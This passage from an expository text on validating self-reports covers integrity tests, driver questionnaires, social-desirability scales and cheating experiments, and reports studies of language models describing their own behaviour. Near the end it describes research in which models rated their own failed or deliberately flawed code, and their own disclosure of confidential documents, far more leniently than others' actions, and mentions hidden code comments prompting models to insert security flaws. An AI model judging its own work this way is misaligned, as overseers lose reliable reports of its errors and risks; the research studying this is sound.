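Nearly two decades later, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis with stricter inclusion criteria in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*. They included only studies that met professional standards for test validation and examined how integrity scales predict individual workers' behaviour. This left 104 studies with 134 independent samples, and the resulting estimates were consistently lower than the earlier ones.

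| Criterion | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .34 | .15 |
| Misconduct, all measures | .47 | .32 |
| Misconduct, admissions | .58 | .42 |
| Misconduct, external measures | .32 | .15 (records), .11 (others' reports) |

The columns are not fully comparable, because the earlier figures include a correction for range restriction and the later ones do not. Van Iddekinge and colleagues had little information about range restriction, but an illustrative correction raised their figure for job performance only from .15 to .18. Both reviews still found much higher validity against admissions than against external measures.

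### Inflated admissions or missing thefts

Either shared bias in the admissions or undetected offences in the records could produce this gap, as the earlier algebra showed. Ones and colleagues acknowledged that their data could not determine how much of either was going on. But their detailed breakdown contains a useful comparison. It gives these average validities for overt tests taken by applicants:

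| Criterion | Theft | Broad misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, collected with the test | .42 | .46 |
| External measures, collected later | .13 | .39 |

Records and admissions give fairly similar answers for broad misconduct and differ widely only for theft. Undetected offences would produce this pattern, because an employer will almost certainly notice that someone is late or absent but may never learn who took the money. If shared bias from the wish to look good were the whole explanation, we would expect a large gap for both kinds of misconduct. Such bias could still produce some of the pattern if people are more ashamed of theft than of lateness.

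Ones and colleagues doubted that a poor criterion explained the low figure for theft. They had found no estimate of the measurement consistency of theft records, so they used .69, the average for misconduct of all kinds. They calculated that even if the true value were only .30, the validity would rise from .13 to no more than .20. But .30 may be far too high. If firms catch one thief in ten, as in the earlier example of cameras and stock audits, the consistency is only about .10, and the same calculation gives a validity of .34, which closes most of the gap with the .42 found with admissions. Whether a poor criterion explains the low figure therefore depends almost entirely on the detection rate, which nobody knows.

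Admissions and test scores also seem to share something besides real misconduct, such as a willingness to say discreditable things about oneself. Ones and colleagues defend admissions by citing research on juvenile delinquents, in which admissions correlate about .50 with actual behaviour. If admissions of theft at work are equally accurate, and theft itself is the only thing linking them to test scores, the test would have to correlate about .84 with actual theft to produce the observed correlation of .42 between scores and admissions. Such a high correlation is hard to believe of any questionnaire, though the calculation is rough because the delinquency studies must also have measured behaviour imperfectly.

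Results for current employees support the same conclusion. Among 27,887 employees, overt tests correlated .99 with admissions of broad misconduct after correction. A correlation this high means that people ranked almost identically on both measures, which is more plausible for two versions of the same questions than for a forecast and an independent outcome. However, admissions cannot be the only problem, because the correlation with external measures was .94 when they were collected at the same time as the test scores and .09 when they were collected later. Ones and colleagues could not readily explain the .09.

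Employees' admissions correlated more strongly with test scores than applicants' did (.99 against .46 for broad misconduct). Ones and colleagues attributed this to applicants hiding what they had done. The difference does not rule out shared bias, even though applicants have more to gain from looking good. Bias raises a correlation only if people differ in how much they shade their answers. If nearly every applicant denies nearly everything, their answers vary too little for bias to raise the correlation much.

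Apart from problems of measurement, theft may be harder to predict than general misconduct because it depends on circumstances. Sackett asks his audience whether they would take $20 from a friend's wallet, a cash drawer, a cash machine, a sales clerk who gives too much change, or a wallet lying in the street. More people would take the money in some of these situations than in others, and a questionnaire completed before hiring contains no information about the opportunities the job will bring. An index that adds up many kinds of misconduct over a year averages out some of the effects of circumstance.

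Undetected theft is therefore a good explanation for the low figure of .13, but a weaker one for the .15 that Van Iddekinge and colleagues found for records, because their figure covers counterproductive behaviour in general. For missed offences alone to reduce .42 to .15, employers would have to overlook about 85% of offenders. That is plausible for theft, but much less so for absence and lateness, to the extent that the records included them. Contamination of the admissions is a modest problem if tests predict visible misconduct at about .39, as Ones and colleagues report, but a serious one if the true figure is closer to .15. Which criterion to trust therefore depends on why the two reviews disagree about external records.

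### The dispute of 2012

The journal that published Van Iddekinge and colleagues' 2012 meta-analysis printed two critical commentaries with it. In the first, *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012) accepted that the new results confirmed a meaningful link between integrity tests and misconduct. They objected to coding errors and to the corrections for measurement error, but their main objection was that the meta-analysis left out laboratory studies, comparisons of contrasted groups such as offenders and non-offenders, and studies that follow a whole store's losses over time.

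The complaint has some force for store losses. Losses include thefts that nobody detects, so a fall in losses after a chain introduces a test avoids the main weakness of personnel records. But the chain may tighten security at the same time, and customers steal too. A store's total also can't show whether the low scorers did the stealing, so it yields no validity coefficient for individuals. In 1992, Ones and colleagues similarly wrote that store-level reductions in losses, polygraph results and comparisons of criminals with other people are not convincing evidence on their own that a test works for selection. They counted such findings as support for the construct instead.

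In the second commentary, *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012) argued that the new meta-analysis covered only part of the evidence and included scales that were not integrity tests. They also criticised it for examining influences on validity one at a time. This criticism is important because, in the 1992 data, studies that used admissions also tended to collect everything at once (a correlation of .74), so a simple comparison of admissions with records is partly a comparison of concurrent with predictive studies. Their own breakdown separated the two effects as far as the data allowed, but no study had collected admissions later than the test, so it could not show how well the tests predict future admissions. Collecting admissions later would remove the effect of filling in both forms on the same day, but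 not the effect of a lasting tendency to present oneself well.

Both commentaries also objected to a comparison between studies by test publishers and studies by others. Van Iddekinge and colleagues had found a validity for job performance of .27 in the publishers' studies and .12 in the rest. An obvious suspicion is that publishers selectively release favourable results. Ones and colleagues replied that other explanations are possible and even likely. Publishers may have access to larger employers, for example, or may study finished tests while academics try out experimental scales. Ones and colleagues had earlier found that published and unpublished coefficients hardly differed (a correlation of −.02), but this does not rule out selective release by publishers, because it compared results by where they appeared rather than by who produced them.

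Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*, stood by their results. Only about 30% of the primary studies they could obtain from the 1993 analysis met their criteria. Some of the types of study they had excluded gave suspiciously high results, with corrected validities of up to .80 when the criterion was a polygraph examination. They added that correcting the disputed values would change their conclusions little or not at all.

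The journal also published an assessment from outside both teams. Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, compared the two meta-analyses on the studies that matter most to an employer, which are predictive studies of applicants with criteria other than self-reports. They concluded that the rules for excluding studies, the statistical corrections and chance were all unlikely to explain the difference. Neither team had documented all its individual estimates in enough detail for anyone to trace the cause.

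More recent debate has focused on range restriction. *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, a reply to a 2023 critique, supports the correction when researchers have the information it needs, but notes that concurrent studies often do not report how the employees were selected. *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* takes the same position. Omitting the correction would lower the integrity-test figure for supervisors' ratings only from .41 to about .34, which is still twice what Van Iddekinge and colleagues found for job performance.

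### Drivers' questionnaires and crash records

Researchers who study driving have the same problem, though they study failures of reliability rather than dishonesty. Crashes are rare for any one driver, and researchers can count them from official records or ask the driver. The most widely used questionnaire is the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire, which British psychologists developed in the late 1980s. Drivers rate how often they do various things while driving, in one version from "never" to "nearly all the time". Researchers usually score deliberate violations, such as speeding, separately from unintended errors, such as misjudging a gap.

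de Winter and Dodou (2010), in *The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as a predictor of accidents*, found 174 studies that used the questionnaire. Violations correlated .13 with the number of accidents that drivers reported, and errors .10. An update by de Winter, Dodou and Stanton (2015), in *A quarter of a century of the DBQ*, covered more than 57,000 drivers and gave .13 for violations and .09 for errors. Recorded accidents were a different matter. The average correlation was .04 for violations, across seven samples, and −.03 for errors, across four.

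De Winter and colleagues argue that low correlations are inevitable here, because rare crashes lower the noise ceiling. If most drivers have a low underlying crash rate and a few a high one (an exponential distribution), the ceiling is

r(max) = √(m / (m + 1))

where m is the average number of crashes per driver in the period. Drivers typically report about 0.5 accidents each over three years, which gives a ceiling of .58. Official records show about 0.16, and the ceiling drops to .37.

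The lower ceiling for recorded accidents would reduce a correlation of .13 with reported accidents to about .08 with recorded ones. The observed average was .04, but the seven samples contained fewer than 1,800 people in total, so it could easily be off by .05 in either direction. On these numbers alone, the scarcity of recorded accidents might explain the whole difference between the correlations for reported and recorded accidents.

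*The Manchester Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as predictor of road traffic accidents* rules out that explanation, at least for the four groups of private and professional drivers it covers. In these groups, the records contained more crashes than the drivers reported, so the ceiling on the correlation should have been higher for the records. The questionnaire still predicted only the self-reported accidents, which the study attributes to bias common to both self-reports. However, each group had between 115 and 291 drivers, so the study could have missed a true correlation of .10 with recorded accidents.

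The psychologist Anders af Wåhlberg, who worked on that study, later re-analysed the whole literature with Barraclough and Freeman in *The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as accident predictor* (2015). De Winter had sent him the raw data from the 2010 meta-analysis, and the two men compared discrepancies by email but still disagreed. The 2015 paper added many unpublished results and again found much larger effects for self-reported accidents than for recorded ones. It estimated the true correlation between violations and accidents at less than .07.

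People who drive more have more opportunities both to break the rules and to crash, so the two can be related even if breaking the rules is harmless. This is part of the case made by af Wåhlberg and colleagues, who found smaller correlations in analyses that allowed for time on the road. But De Winter and colleagues re-analysed data from an earlier study that surveyed new drivers four times. Among the 975 drivers with complete answers, violations predicted accidents about as well after controlling for mileage, age and sex as before. The accidents were self-reported, though, so the analysis addressed mileage but not bias shared by the reports of violations and accidents.

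Data from the same 975 drivers show how hard it is to distinguish bias from a real effect using self-reports alone. When de Winter and colleagues added up the answers and accidents from all four surveys, the correlation between violations and accidents rose from .14 to .24. Adding up the surveys averages out random error but preserves a stable bias, so the correlation should rise whether violations and accidents are really related or some drivers consistently play down both.

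Overlap between the questionnaire items and the outcome only slightly inflated the correlation between the errors scale and self-reported accidents. One item on the scale covers how often the driver has "hit something when reversing", which is itself an accident. That item had the strongest correlation with self-reported accidents of any item, at .31, but removing it lowered the whole scale's correlation only from .19 to .18.

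Neither self-reports nor official records count every crash. Drivers forget about a quarter of their crashes each year, according to Barraclough, af Wåhlberg and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Crashes Using Traffic Offences*, while police files under-report crashes that involve cyclists or pedestrians. They also cite studies in which "lie scales", sets of questions meant to detect people who present themselves too favourably, were related to self-reported crashes but not to recorded ones. This is more direct evidence of contamination than a gap between two validity coefficients, because a lie scale should be related to crashes only through how people answer.

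Shared bias does not affect every questionnaire equally, however. af Wåhlberg, Barraclough and Freeman, in *Personality versus traffic accidents*, looked for the same effect in studies of general personality tests and found none. Barraclough and colleagues report that correlations with personality were larger for recorded crashes than for self-reported ones. Drivers may see no connection between being sociable and having crashed, and so have no reason to make their answers consistent.

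The best evidence that the violations scale measures real conduct is its correlation of .24, across 20 samples, with speed that researchers had recorded in cars or simulators. Most of the drivers came from one study that measured their speed unobtrusively on the road, so they probably did not slow down for the researchers. But speed is only a proxy, and such proxies are weakly related to crashes. Barraclough and colleagues found an average correlation of only .18 between traffic offences and crashes. If violations scores were related to crashes only through conduct of this kind, their correlation with crashes would be roughly .24 × .18, or .04. This matches the average correlation with recorded crashes partly by luck, since offences are an imperfect measure of speeding, but it shows how a questionnaire can describe everyday driving fairly well and still barely help predict who will crash.

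## Self-reports compared with ratings by others

Researchers also validate self-reports against ratings by supervisors, coworkers and friends, who see much more of a person's ordinary conduct than appears in crash or theft records. Because raters can answer the same questions as the respondent on the same scale, researchers can check separately whether people rate themselves too favourably and whether their self-ratings rank them in the right order.

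### Three effects of leniency

Suppose five cashiers took money 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 times last year, and their employer asks each how often they did it. Leniency could produce any of the three sets of answers in the table.

| Cashier | Actual thefts | Constant shift | Unequal shifts | Uniform denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Carol | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Dan | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
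| Eve | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Correlation with actual thefts | | 1.0 | .16 | undefined |

With a constant shift, every cashier leaves out two thefts. The answers add up to 20 instead of 30, so an employer who used them to estimate losses would underestimate them by a third. The answers still rank the cashiers correctly, so an employer who only wanted to know who steals most would get the right answer.

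When the shifts in their answers are unequal, the cashiers again leave out ten thefts in total, eight by Eve and two by Dan. The average answer is 4 in both columns, so comparing averages would not distinguish the two patterns. But the correlation with actual thefts falls to .16, and Eve now looks as honest as Ann. Unequal shifts would not change the ranking if every cashier admitted to half of their thefts, just as it didn't change when the forecasts were all too low by a factor of ten. The ranking becomes less accurate when the people with the most to hide also hide a larger share of it, or when the size of the shift is unrelated to conduct.

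Uniform denial leaves no order at all. Everyone answers zero, and no statistical correction can recover who stole more.

Real studies rarely have a record of actual thefts. Instead, they use another person's rating, which may also be too lenient or too severe. When self-ratings and supervisors' ratings differ, at least one of them is inaccurate, but the difference doesn't show which one.

### Supervisors and friends

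*Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (2009), a meta-analysis of 128 samples, found that employees' ratings of their own work correlated only .22 with their supervisors' ratings. In Western samples, employees rated themselves 0.32 standard deviations higher than their supervisors did. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves with the same spread, the average self-rating is higher than about 63% of the supervisors' ratings. Adding the same amount to every self-rating could produce the difference in averages, but it would not lower the correlation.

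Some of the disagreement is noise in the supervisors' ratings. Ones and colleagues used a figure of .52 for the ratings' consistency, and *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* reports the same figure. At that level of consistency, even a perfect measure of performance would be expected to correlate only .72 with the ratings. Self-ratings correlate .22 with them, less than a third of that limit. Allowing for measurement error raises this correlation to .34, so noise explains only part of the gap.

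The leniency also varied with the working context and with the format and content of the rating scale, so subtracting 0.32 from every self-rating would not reliably correct for it.

On average, people do not rate their own personalities more favorably than others rate them. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis, compared average self-ratings with other people's average ratings on the Big Five, the five broad traits that many personality questionnaires measure. Across 33,033 people, self-ratings were lower by only .038 of a standard deviation. The difference was moderate only when the other raters were strangers, and the paper's interpretation is that people are critical of those they don't know.

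However, friends' ratings may also be lenient. Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021), in *Are social desirability scales desirable?*, point out that people who describe a respondent are usually close to her and want to portray her well. If respondents and their friends are equally lenient, their average ratings will match and both will be too high. Lanz and colleagues add that such informants may judge honesty less accurately than some other traits.

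*An other perspective on personality*, another meta-analysis, nonetheless found that other people's ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did, and that adding them to self-ratings improved prediction. Some of the advantage for job performance may arise because the measure of performance, a supervisor's rating, is also an outside opinion. That explanation works less well for academic achievement. When researchers unobtrusively recorded people's daily behaviour over four days, close acquaintances had predicted it about as accurately as the people themselves. However, most daily behaviour is easy for others to see, so this result may not extend to hidden acts such as theft.

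### Misconduct that coworkers don't see

Employees' self-reports of misconduct at work correlate moderately to strongly with reports by their supervisors and coworkers. The two kinds of report also have mostly similar relationships with other commonly measured variables, and adding observers' reports to self-reports usually explains little more of the variation in those variables.

Employees also report more misconduct than observers report about them. If observers saw everything, leniency in self-reports would make employees report less than observers do. Observers probably miss much of the misconduct, so their ratings are a deficient criterion. Self-reports can still be incomplete. For example, an employee who has stolen ten times might admit to five thefts when her coworker has noticed only one.

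Integrity tests seem to be an exception to this similarity. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that the tests predicted employees' own admissions of misconduct far better than they predicted reports by others. Part of that gap may exist because observers miss some misconduct, and part because the same biases affect both employees' test answers and their admissions.

How much observers miss depends on the behaviour. Researchers found that coworkers and supervisors had the least chance of noticing acts such as daydreaming or discussing confidential information with an outsider. Swearing at a colleague and being rude were easier to observe, although the acts were generally hard to observe. Self-reports and observers' ratings tended to agree less about acts that were harder to see. Good agreement about rudeness is therefore not evidence that either source is accurate about leaked information.

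An observer's report contains almost no information about the frequency of very well hidden acts. Suppose a coworker notices one theft in fifty. She has a 96% chance (.98²) of noticing none of Ann's two thefts and an 82% chance (.98¹⁰) of noticing none of Eve's ten. If the form still requires a rating, she has to rely on something else, such as how much she likes Eve. This can make a deficient criterion contaminated as well.

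Letting employees choose who rates them can make failures even less likely to be reported. *Does your Co-Worker Know What you’re Doing?* (2007) compared 136 matched pairs of reports, with each employee giving the second form to a coworker familiar with her behaviour. This ensures that the coworker knows something about the employee, but a dishonest employee could pick a friend, or someone who had noticed nothing.

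### Social-desirability scales

If other people can't supply a good enough criterion, researchers can try to measure the leniency itself with a social-desirability scale and remove it. The scale consists of statements that describe admirable but uncommon behaviour, such as "I always obey laws, even if I am unlikely to get caught." They assume that hardly anyone can truthfully agree with many of these statements, so a person who does is probably exaggerating. The "lie scales" that researchers have used with drivers are scales of this kind.

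The usual adjustment removes whatever the self-report and the criterion share with the scale:

r(adjusted) = (r(XY) − r(XS) × r(YS)) / √((1 − r(XS)²) × (1 − r(YS)²))

X is the self-report, Y is the criterion and S is the social-desirability scale. In the earlier example, shared bias raised a true correlation of .15 to .40. A scale that perfectly measured the wish to look good would correlate −.55 with both the questionnaire and the admissions, and the formula would then give .14, close to the true value.

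Suppose the scale measures honesty instead. A questionnaire correlates .40 with conduct in a staged test, and the scale correlates .70 with the questionnaire and .50 with conduct. The same formula reduces the .40 to .08, and the researcher wrongly concludes that a useful questionnaire is almost worthless.

Researchers have long disputed which of these cases is closer to reality. *Dishonest responding or true virtue?* calls it a "simple but troubling proposition" that high scorers are honest. In *Rethinking Trait Conceptions of Social Desirability Scales*, de Vries, Zettler and Hilbig linked impression management to the personality trait honesty-humility. Impression management is the part of one widely used scale that is meant to detect deliberate exaggeration. Their main study of 1,106 students and people who knew them well found positive agreement between self-ratings and ratings by others.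 A habit of exaggerating on forms should not produce such agreement alone, although friends who want to be kind could.

Social desirability scales have generally failed to improve the validity of personality measures, according to *A Meta‐Analytic Multitrait Multirater Separation of Substance and Style*. This meta-analysis used ratings by several people to separate real traits from habits of responding. Lanz and colleagues summarise it as showing that the scores reflected both, but traits more than habits. They object that the meta-analysis covered only one scale and relied entirely on questionnaires. *Rethinking Social Desirability Scales*, a review that applied six criteria to impression-management scales, also found them unsatisfactory as measures of a response style. Lanz and colleagues cite work by the same author that suggests the scores may partly reflect self-control.

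Lanz and colleagues wanted a criterion that was not another questionnaire, so they pooled 41 samples in which 8,980 people had filled in a social-desirability scale and played an economic game, such as the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another, who has no say. They reasoned that high scorers should be less generous than others if they are exaggerating and more generous if they are truly virtuous. The correlation was close to zero, and neither the details of the game nor the choice of scale changed this conclusion.

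This result is only weak evidence against either theory. If the wish to look good is unrelated to generosity, even a perfect measure of that wish would have zero correlation with giving. The scales could also still measure honesty, because a player who keeps all the money in a dictator game hasn't lied. But a high score could come from someone who truthfully reports very good behaviour or from someone who is lying. Studies also disagree about which scales can detect faking. Some support the Marlowe-Crowne scale, one of the oldest, while another found that it failed and a newer scale worked. Lanz and colleagues advise researchers and practitioners to stop using social-desirability scales altogether.

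The driving studies offer some support for the older view, because a scale that measured real virtue should have predicted recorded crashes as well as self-reported ones. But recorded crashes are a noisy measure, so a weak relationship with them could easily have gone undetected.

### Twenty-five models and 151 human raters

Language models also tend to give socially desirable answers. Contreras cites work by Salecha and colleagues in which models' answers shifted towards the desirable end of each trait, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as they answered more items. The shifts were larger in more capable models. Contreras prevented this build-up by putting each item in a fresh conversation.

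Most earlier studies had given models questionnaires written for people. If the answers didn't match behaviour, this might have been because human traits such as extraversion don't describe how models differ. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Of these, 240 were statements that a model rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and 60 were scenarios with four possible responses. The 25 models came from 17 developers.

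Contreras used factor analysis, which groups statements whose scores rise and fall together, to reduce 100 of the 240 statements to five scales. Responsiveness covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request. Deference covers treating instructions as fixed and withholding judgement. Guardedness covers caution and refusal, boldness covers original and confident answers, and verbosity covers preambles, disclaimers and offers to continue.

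To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five replies to each from every model, or 2,500 replies in total. Three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the replies on the same five qualities, but never rated replies from their own developer's models. The 151 human raters supplied 906 sets of ratings for a subset of 300 replies. The table shows how the models' average scores correlated.

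| Quality | Self-report and humans | Self-report and AI judges | Humans and AI judges | Measurement consistency of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 |
| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 | |

Noise in the human ratings can't explain the low average correlation of .09. The noise ceilings range from about .55 to .78, and human raters and AI judges agreed at .51 on average, so the models differed in ways that outsiders could detect. Even after correction for measurement error, four of the five correlations are between −.18 and .26. The self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness, because the human ratings were most consistent for that trait. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded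 than the average model, while the human raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average.

Every model rated itself low on deference, with averages from 1.01 to 1.98 on the five-point scale. The small differences between models were stable across sets of runs, but the resulting order did not match the human ratings. Those ratings were a weak criterion for deference, since agreement between humans and AI judges was only .25.

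Verbosity is the exception. Self-reported verbosity correlated .40 with human ratings, which is 71% of the highest value that the noise allows, but only .12 with the number of words a model wrote. The self-reports seem to measure with some accuracy how much a model adds without being asked, rather than how long its replies are.

The form of the question also affected the answers. For the same candidate traits, the models' ranking on the direct statements was almost unrelated to their ranking on the scenarios (an average correlation of −.07). This complicates the conclusion that models can't describe themselves, because answers to a different kind of question might have matched behaviour better. Contreras did not compare the scenario answers with the ratings.

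### How much 25 models can show

For any one quality, the 95% confidence interval extends about .35 to .45 on either side of the correlation. The interval for verbosity runs from −.18 to .70, so even the study's best result is compatible with no relationship. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. The average over all five qualities is more precise, and its interval has an upper limit of .18, which rules out a moderate overall match.

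The 25 models are also not independent, because several come from the same developers and share training data and methods. The effective sample is therefore smaller than 25. No single developer's models account for the main correlations, but the verbosity scale changes considerably without OpenAI's four models.

Twenty requests are a small sample of behaviour, too. When Contreras used only the four requests that targeted each quality, the correlation for guardedness rose from −.14 to .35, and the one for responsiveness fell from .18 to −.42. These correlations depend on too few ratings to be convincing. The correlation for guardedness had also been positive in an earlier version of the analysis, which failed to reverse the scoring of some items. Correcting that error removed the positive correlation but did not change the main conclusion.

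None of the five scales measures honesty, and none of the behaviour was rare. Deference is related to sycophancy but broader. The study therefore shows that models can be wrong about their own common, visible habits, but it does not directly estimate how well they report deception or serious error.

### AI judges as a criterion

For responsiveness, self-reports correlated .53 with AI judges' ratings and .18 with human ratings. A researcher who had used only AI judges would probably have concluded that the self-reports were valid. The difference between the two correlations had a p-value of .042, which would not remain significant after correcting for testing five qualities.

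Noise in the human ratings seems to explain only part of the gap, because correcting the .18 for measurement error raises it to .26, still well below .53. Another possible explanation is contamination, in which something influences both the AI judges and the self-reports but not the human raters, such as an idea of how a helpful assistant should sound.

Contreras tested this with algebra. Suppose real responsiveness is all that links the three measures. Call their loadings on it a for self-reports, b for AI judges and c for humans. The correlation between self-reports and humans is then a × c. Multiplying the other two correlations gives (a × b) × (b × c), which is a × c × b². Since b² can't exceed 1, the correlation between self-reports and humans should be at least .53 × .59, or about .31. The observed correlation is lower, at .18, as we would expect if there were contamination. But the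 confidence interval for the shortfall includes zero, so the data from 25 models don't rule out the simpler explanation that responsiveness alone links the measures.

If the AI judges and the self-reports share a bias, it isn't an obvious one. The correlation between them rose to .67 when reply length, formatting and exclamation marks were controlled for. Length did affect the judges' verbosity ratings, which correlated .87 with word count, compared with .44 for the human ratings.

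Using three judges averages out their individual quirks but would not remove a bias they shared. High agreement between AI judges therefore does not establish that they are a good criterion. Human raters are also an imperfect standard, and in this study they agreed poorly about how responsive individual replies were. Contreras recommends checking AI judges against human ratings when the quality being rated is abstract.

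### Models judging their own actions

AI judges can also be lenient about their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same actions in different formats. In the baseline format, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in one reply.

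The actions included computer code, use of email and other tools, and answers to ethical and factual questions. For some of the code, Khullar and colleagues could check whether it worked by running software tests. They measured how well the ratings separated code that passed from code that failed, using the same accuracy index the National Research Council used for the polygraph. A score of .99 means a randomly chosen piece of code that passed gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen piece that failed 99% of the time.

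When GPT-5 rated its own code, it scored .99 in the baseline format, .92 in the previous-turn format and .89 in the same-turn format. Raising all the ratings by the same amount could not have caused this drop, because that would not have changed their order. The ratings rose more for failed code than for working code, so GPT-5 was more lenient toward failed code, where accurate ratings mattered most.

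The effect was sometimes large for risky actions. In one test, Khullar and colleagues hid comments in the code that prompted the model to introduce security flaws, and kept only the cases in which it did so. Models were five times as likely to approve the flawed code in a self-attributing format as in the baseline. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline format, and at 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

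Telling a model that it wrote the code had little effect on its risk ratings. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt named the model itself as the author, named another model or gave no author. Where the action appeared in the conversation and whether the model had actually produced it mattered far more. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, it scored .99 even in the formats that presented the code as its own, which is good evidence that the formats don't simply make every rating more lenient.

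The bias was weaker and less consistent on ethical essays that the models had not written, where the average ratings of seven of the ten models shifted against the model itself. But some bias appeared in the computer-use scenarios, even though the models had not taken those actions. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before answering did not consistently reduce the bias. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in long pieces of work is unknown.

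These results mean that a model's account of a past act can depend on the conversation in which the researcher asks for it. A model that correctly identifies its faulty code in a new conversation may overlook the same fault in the conversation where it wrote the code. Testing it on other models' code would not reveal the problem. A researcher who wants to know how accurately a model reports on its own work therefore has to ask about work it has just done, in the same conversation, as users would.

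## Cheating experiments and surveys of known offenders

When misconduct leaves no record and coworkers cannot see it, psychologists can give people a chance to cheat for money and compare their behaviour with their self-reports. They can also question people whose offences are already known, so that any denial is plainly false. But most cheating experiments show how many people lied without identifying them, and offenders who have been caught may differ from those who have not.

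### Private die rolls

In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) had participants roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. Participants could falsely report a high number without any risk. But a fair die shows each number equally often, so if a group reports too many high numbers, some of its members must have lied.

A simpler version pays only for one result, such as a four. Suppose that the chance of winning is p and that a share q of the participants claim a win. If nobody who wins denies it, the share of losers who lied is

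cheating rate = (q − p) / (1 − p)

If 35% of participants claim a one-in-six win, the cheating rate is (.35 − .167) / .833, or about 22%. With 200 participants, the margin of error is about eight percentage points.

The experimenter learns much less about each person from this result. Out of every 35 people who claim a win, about 17 really won, and the experimenter can't tell them from the 18 who lied. Honest winners are like the honest cashiers who are wrongly accused because of the shop's books, so the earlier formula for false accusations applies here. It gives a multiplier of .72, so a questionnaire that correlates .30 with willingness to lie would correlate about .22 with claims of a win. With a coin instead of a die, half of the honest participants would win and the correlation would fall to .13. The correlation also falls further when lying is rarer. If only 2% of people were willing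 to lie about the die, the questionnaire's correlation with their claims would be .09.

An experimenter can avoid this noise by secretly recording the rolls. One small study secretly filmed the die and left out everyone who had really won. But participants who suspect they are being recorded may behave better than they would in private.

### Honesty-Humility

HEXACO personality questionnaires measure six broad traits, including Honesty-Humility. People who score high on this trait describe themselves as sincere, fair, modest and uninterested in luxury. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, tested how well this self-description predicts cheating by reanalysing the raw data from 16 studies with 5,002 responses. All the studies used real money and tasks in which participants reported whether they had won.

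Earlier analyses often ignored the honest winners, which made the trait's effect look too small. Heck and colleagues instead modelled each person's chance of claiming a win as the chance that she was prepared to lie, plus the chance that she was honest and won. They estimated that about 26% of people were prepared to lie, with an interval from 19% to 34%.

Each increase of one standard deviation in Honesty-Humility roughly halved the odds of dishonesty (odds ratio 0.53). Among people one standard deviation below the average score, 38.1% were prepared to lie, compared with 14.8% of those one standard deviation above it. If scores follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a correlation of about .26 between low scores and willingness to lie. Ten of the studies used a game with a one-in-four chance of winning, where the correlation between low scores and claiming a win would be about .17.

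This effect is large enough to be useful in research on groups, but too small to identify individual liars. The estimated probability of dishonesty was below one half for 92% of participants. An employer who rejected only applicants with an estimated probability above one half would therefore reject few people and hire most of the liars.

Some of the questionnaire's items are very close to the behaviour it is supposed to predict, such as whether the respondent would steal a million dollars if she knew she could never get caught. But the association did not depend on such items alone, since sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed each predicted cheating separately. These results are tentative because only two or three items measured each trait.

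The association is also unlikely to arise simply because participants remembered their questionnaire answers and tried to act consistently with them. In half of the studies, at least two weeks passed between the questionnaire and the cheating task, and Heck and colleagues found clear evidence that the association was not weaker in these studies.

A lasting wish to look honest is harder to rule out, because participants also report the die roll to the experimenter. Someone with this wish might describe herself favourably and also avoid claiming a win that looked suspicious. We might then expect the trait's effect to change with the chance of winning, because an unlikely win looks more suspicious. Heck and colleagues found evidence against the change they had predicted, but the chance of winning did not vary much between studies.

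None of the other five HEXACO traits clearly predicted cheating. Agreeableness, measured by a Big Five questionnaire, did predict it, but added nothing once Honesty-Humility was known. Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2025), in *Filling in the missing pieces*, later tested 1,916 people with two paid measures of dishonesty. According to the University of Marburg's announcement of the study, *New publication* (2024), several other measures of agreeableness predicted dishonesty but again added nothing beyond Honesty-Humility. Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism also predicted it, almost entirely because of what the four traits have in common.

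### From the laboratory to the tram

Lying about a die roll is a proxy criterion, and its value depends on whether people who lie in an experiment also misbehave elsewhere. *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field* (Dai, Galeotti and Villeval, 2016) tested this with 279 public transport passengers in Lyon. Recruiters approached 244 of them as they got off trams and buses, and invited only people without a monthly pass. They asked passengers to keep their used tickets, supposedly so the researchers could replace them. At the end of the session, 102 of the 244 could not produce a validated ticket.

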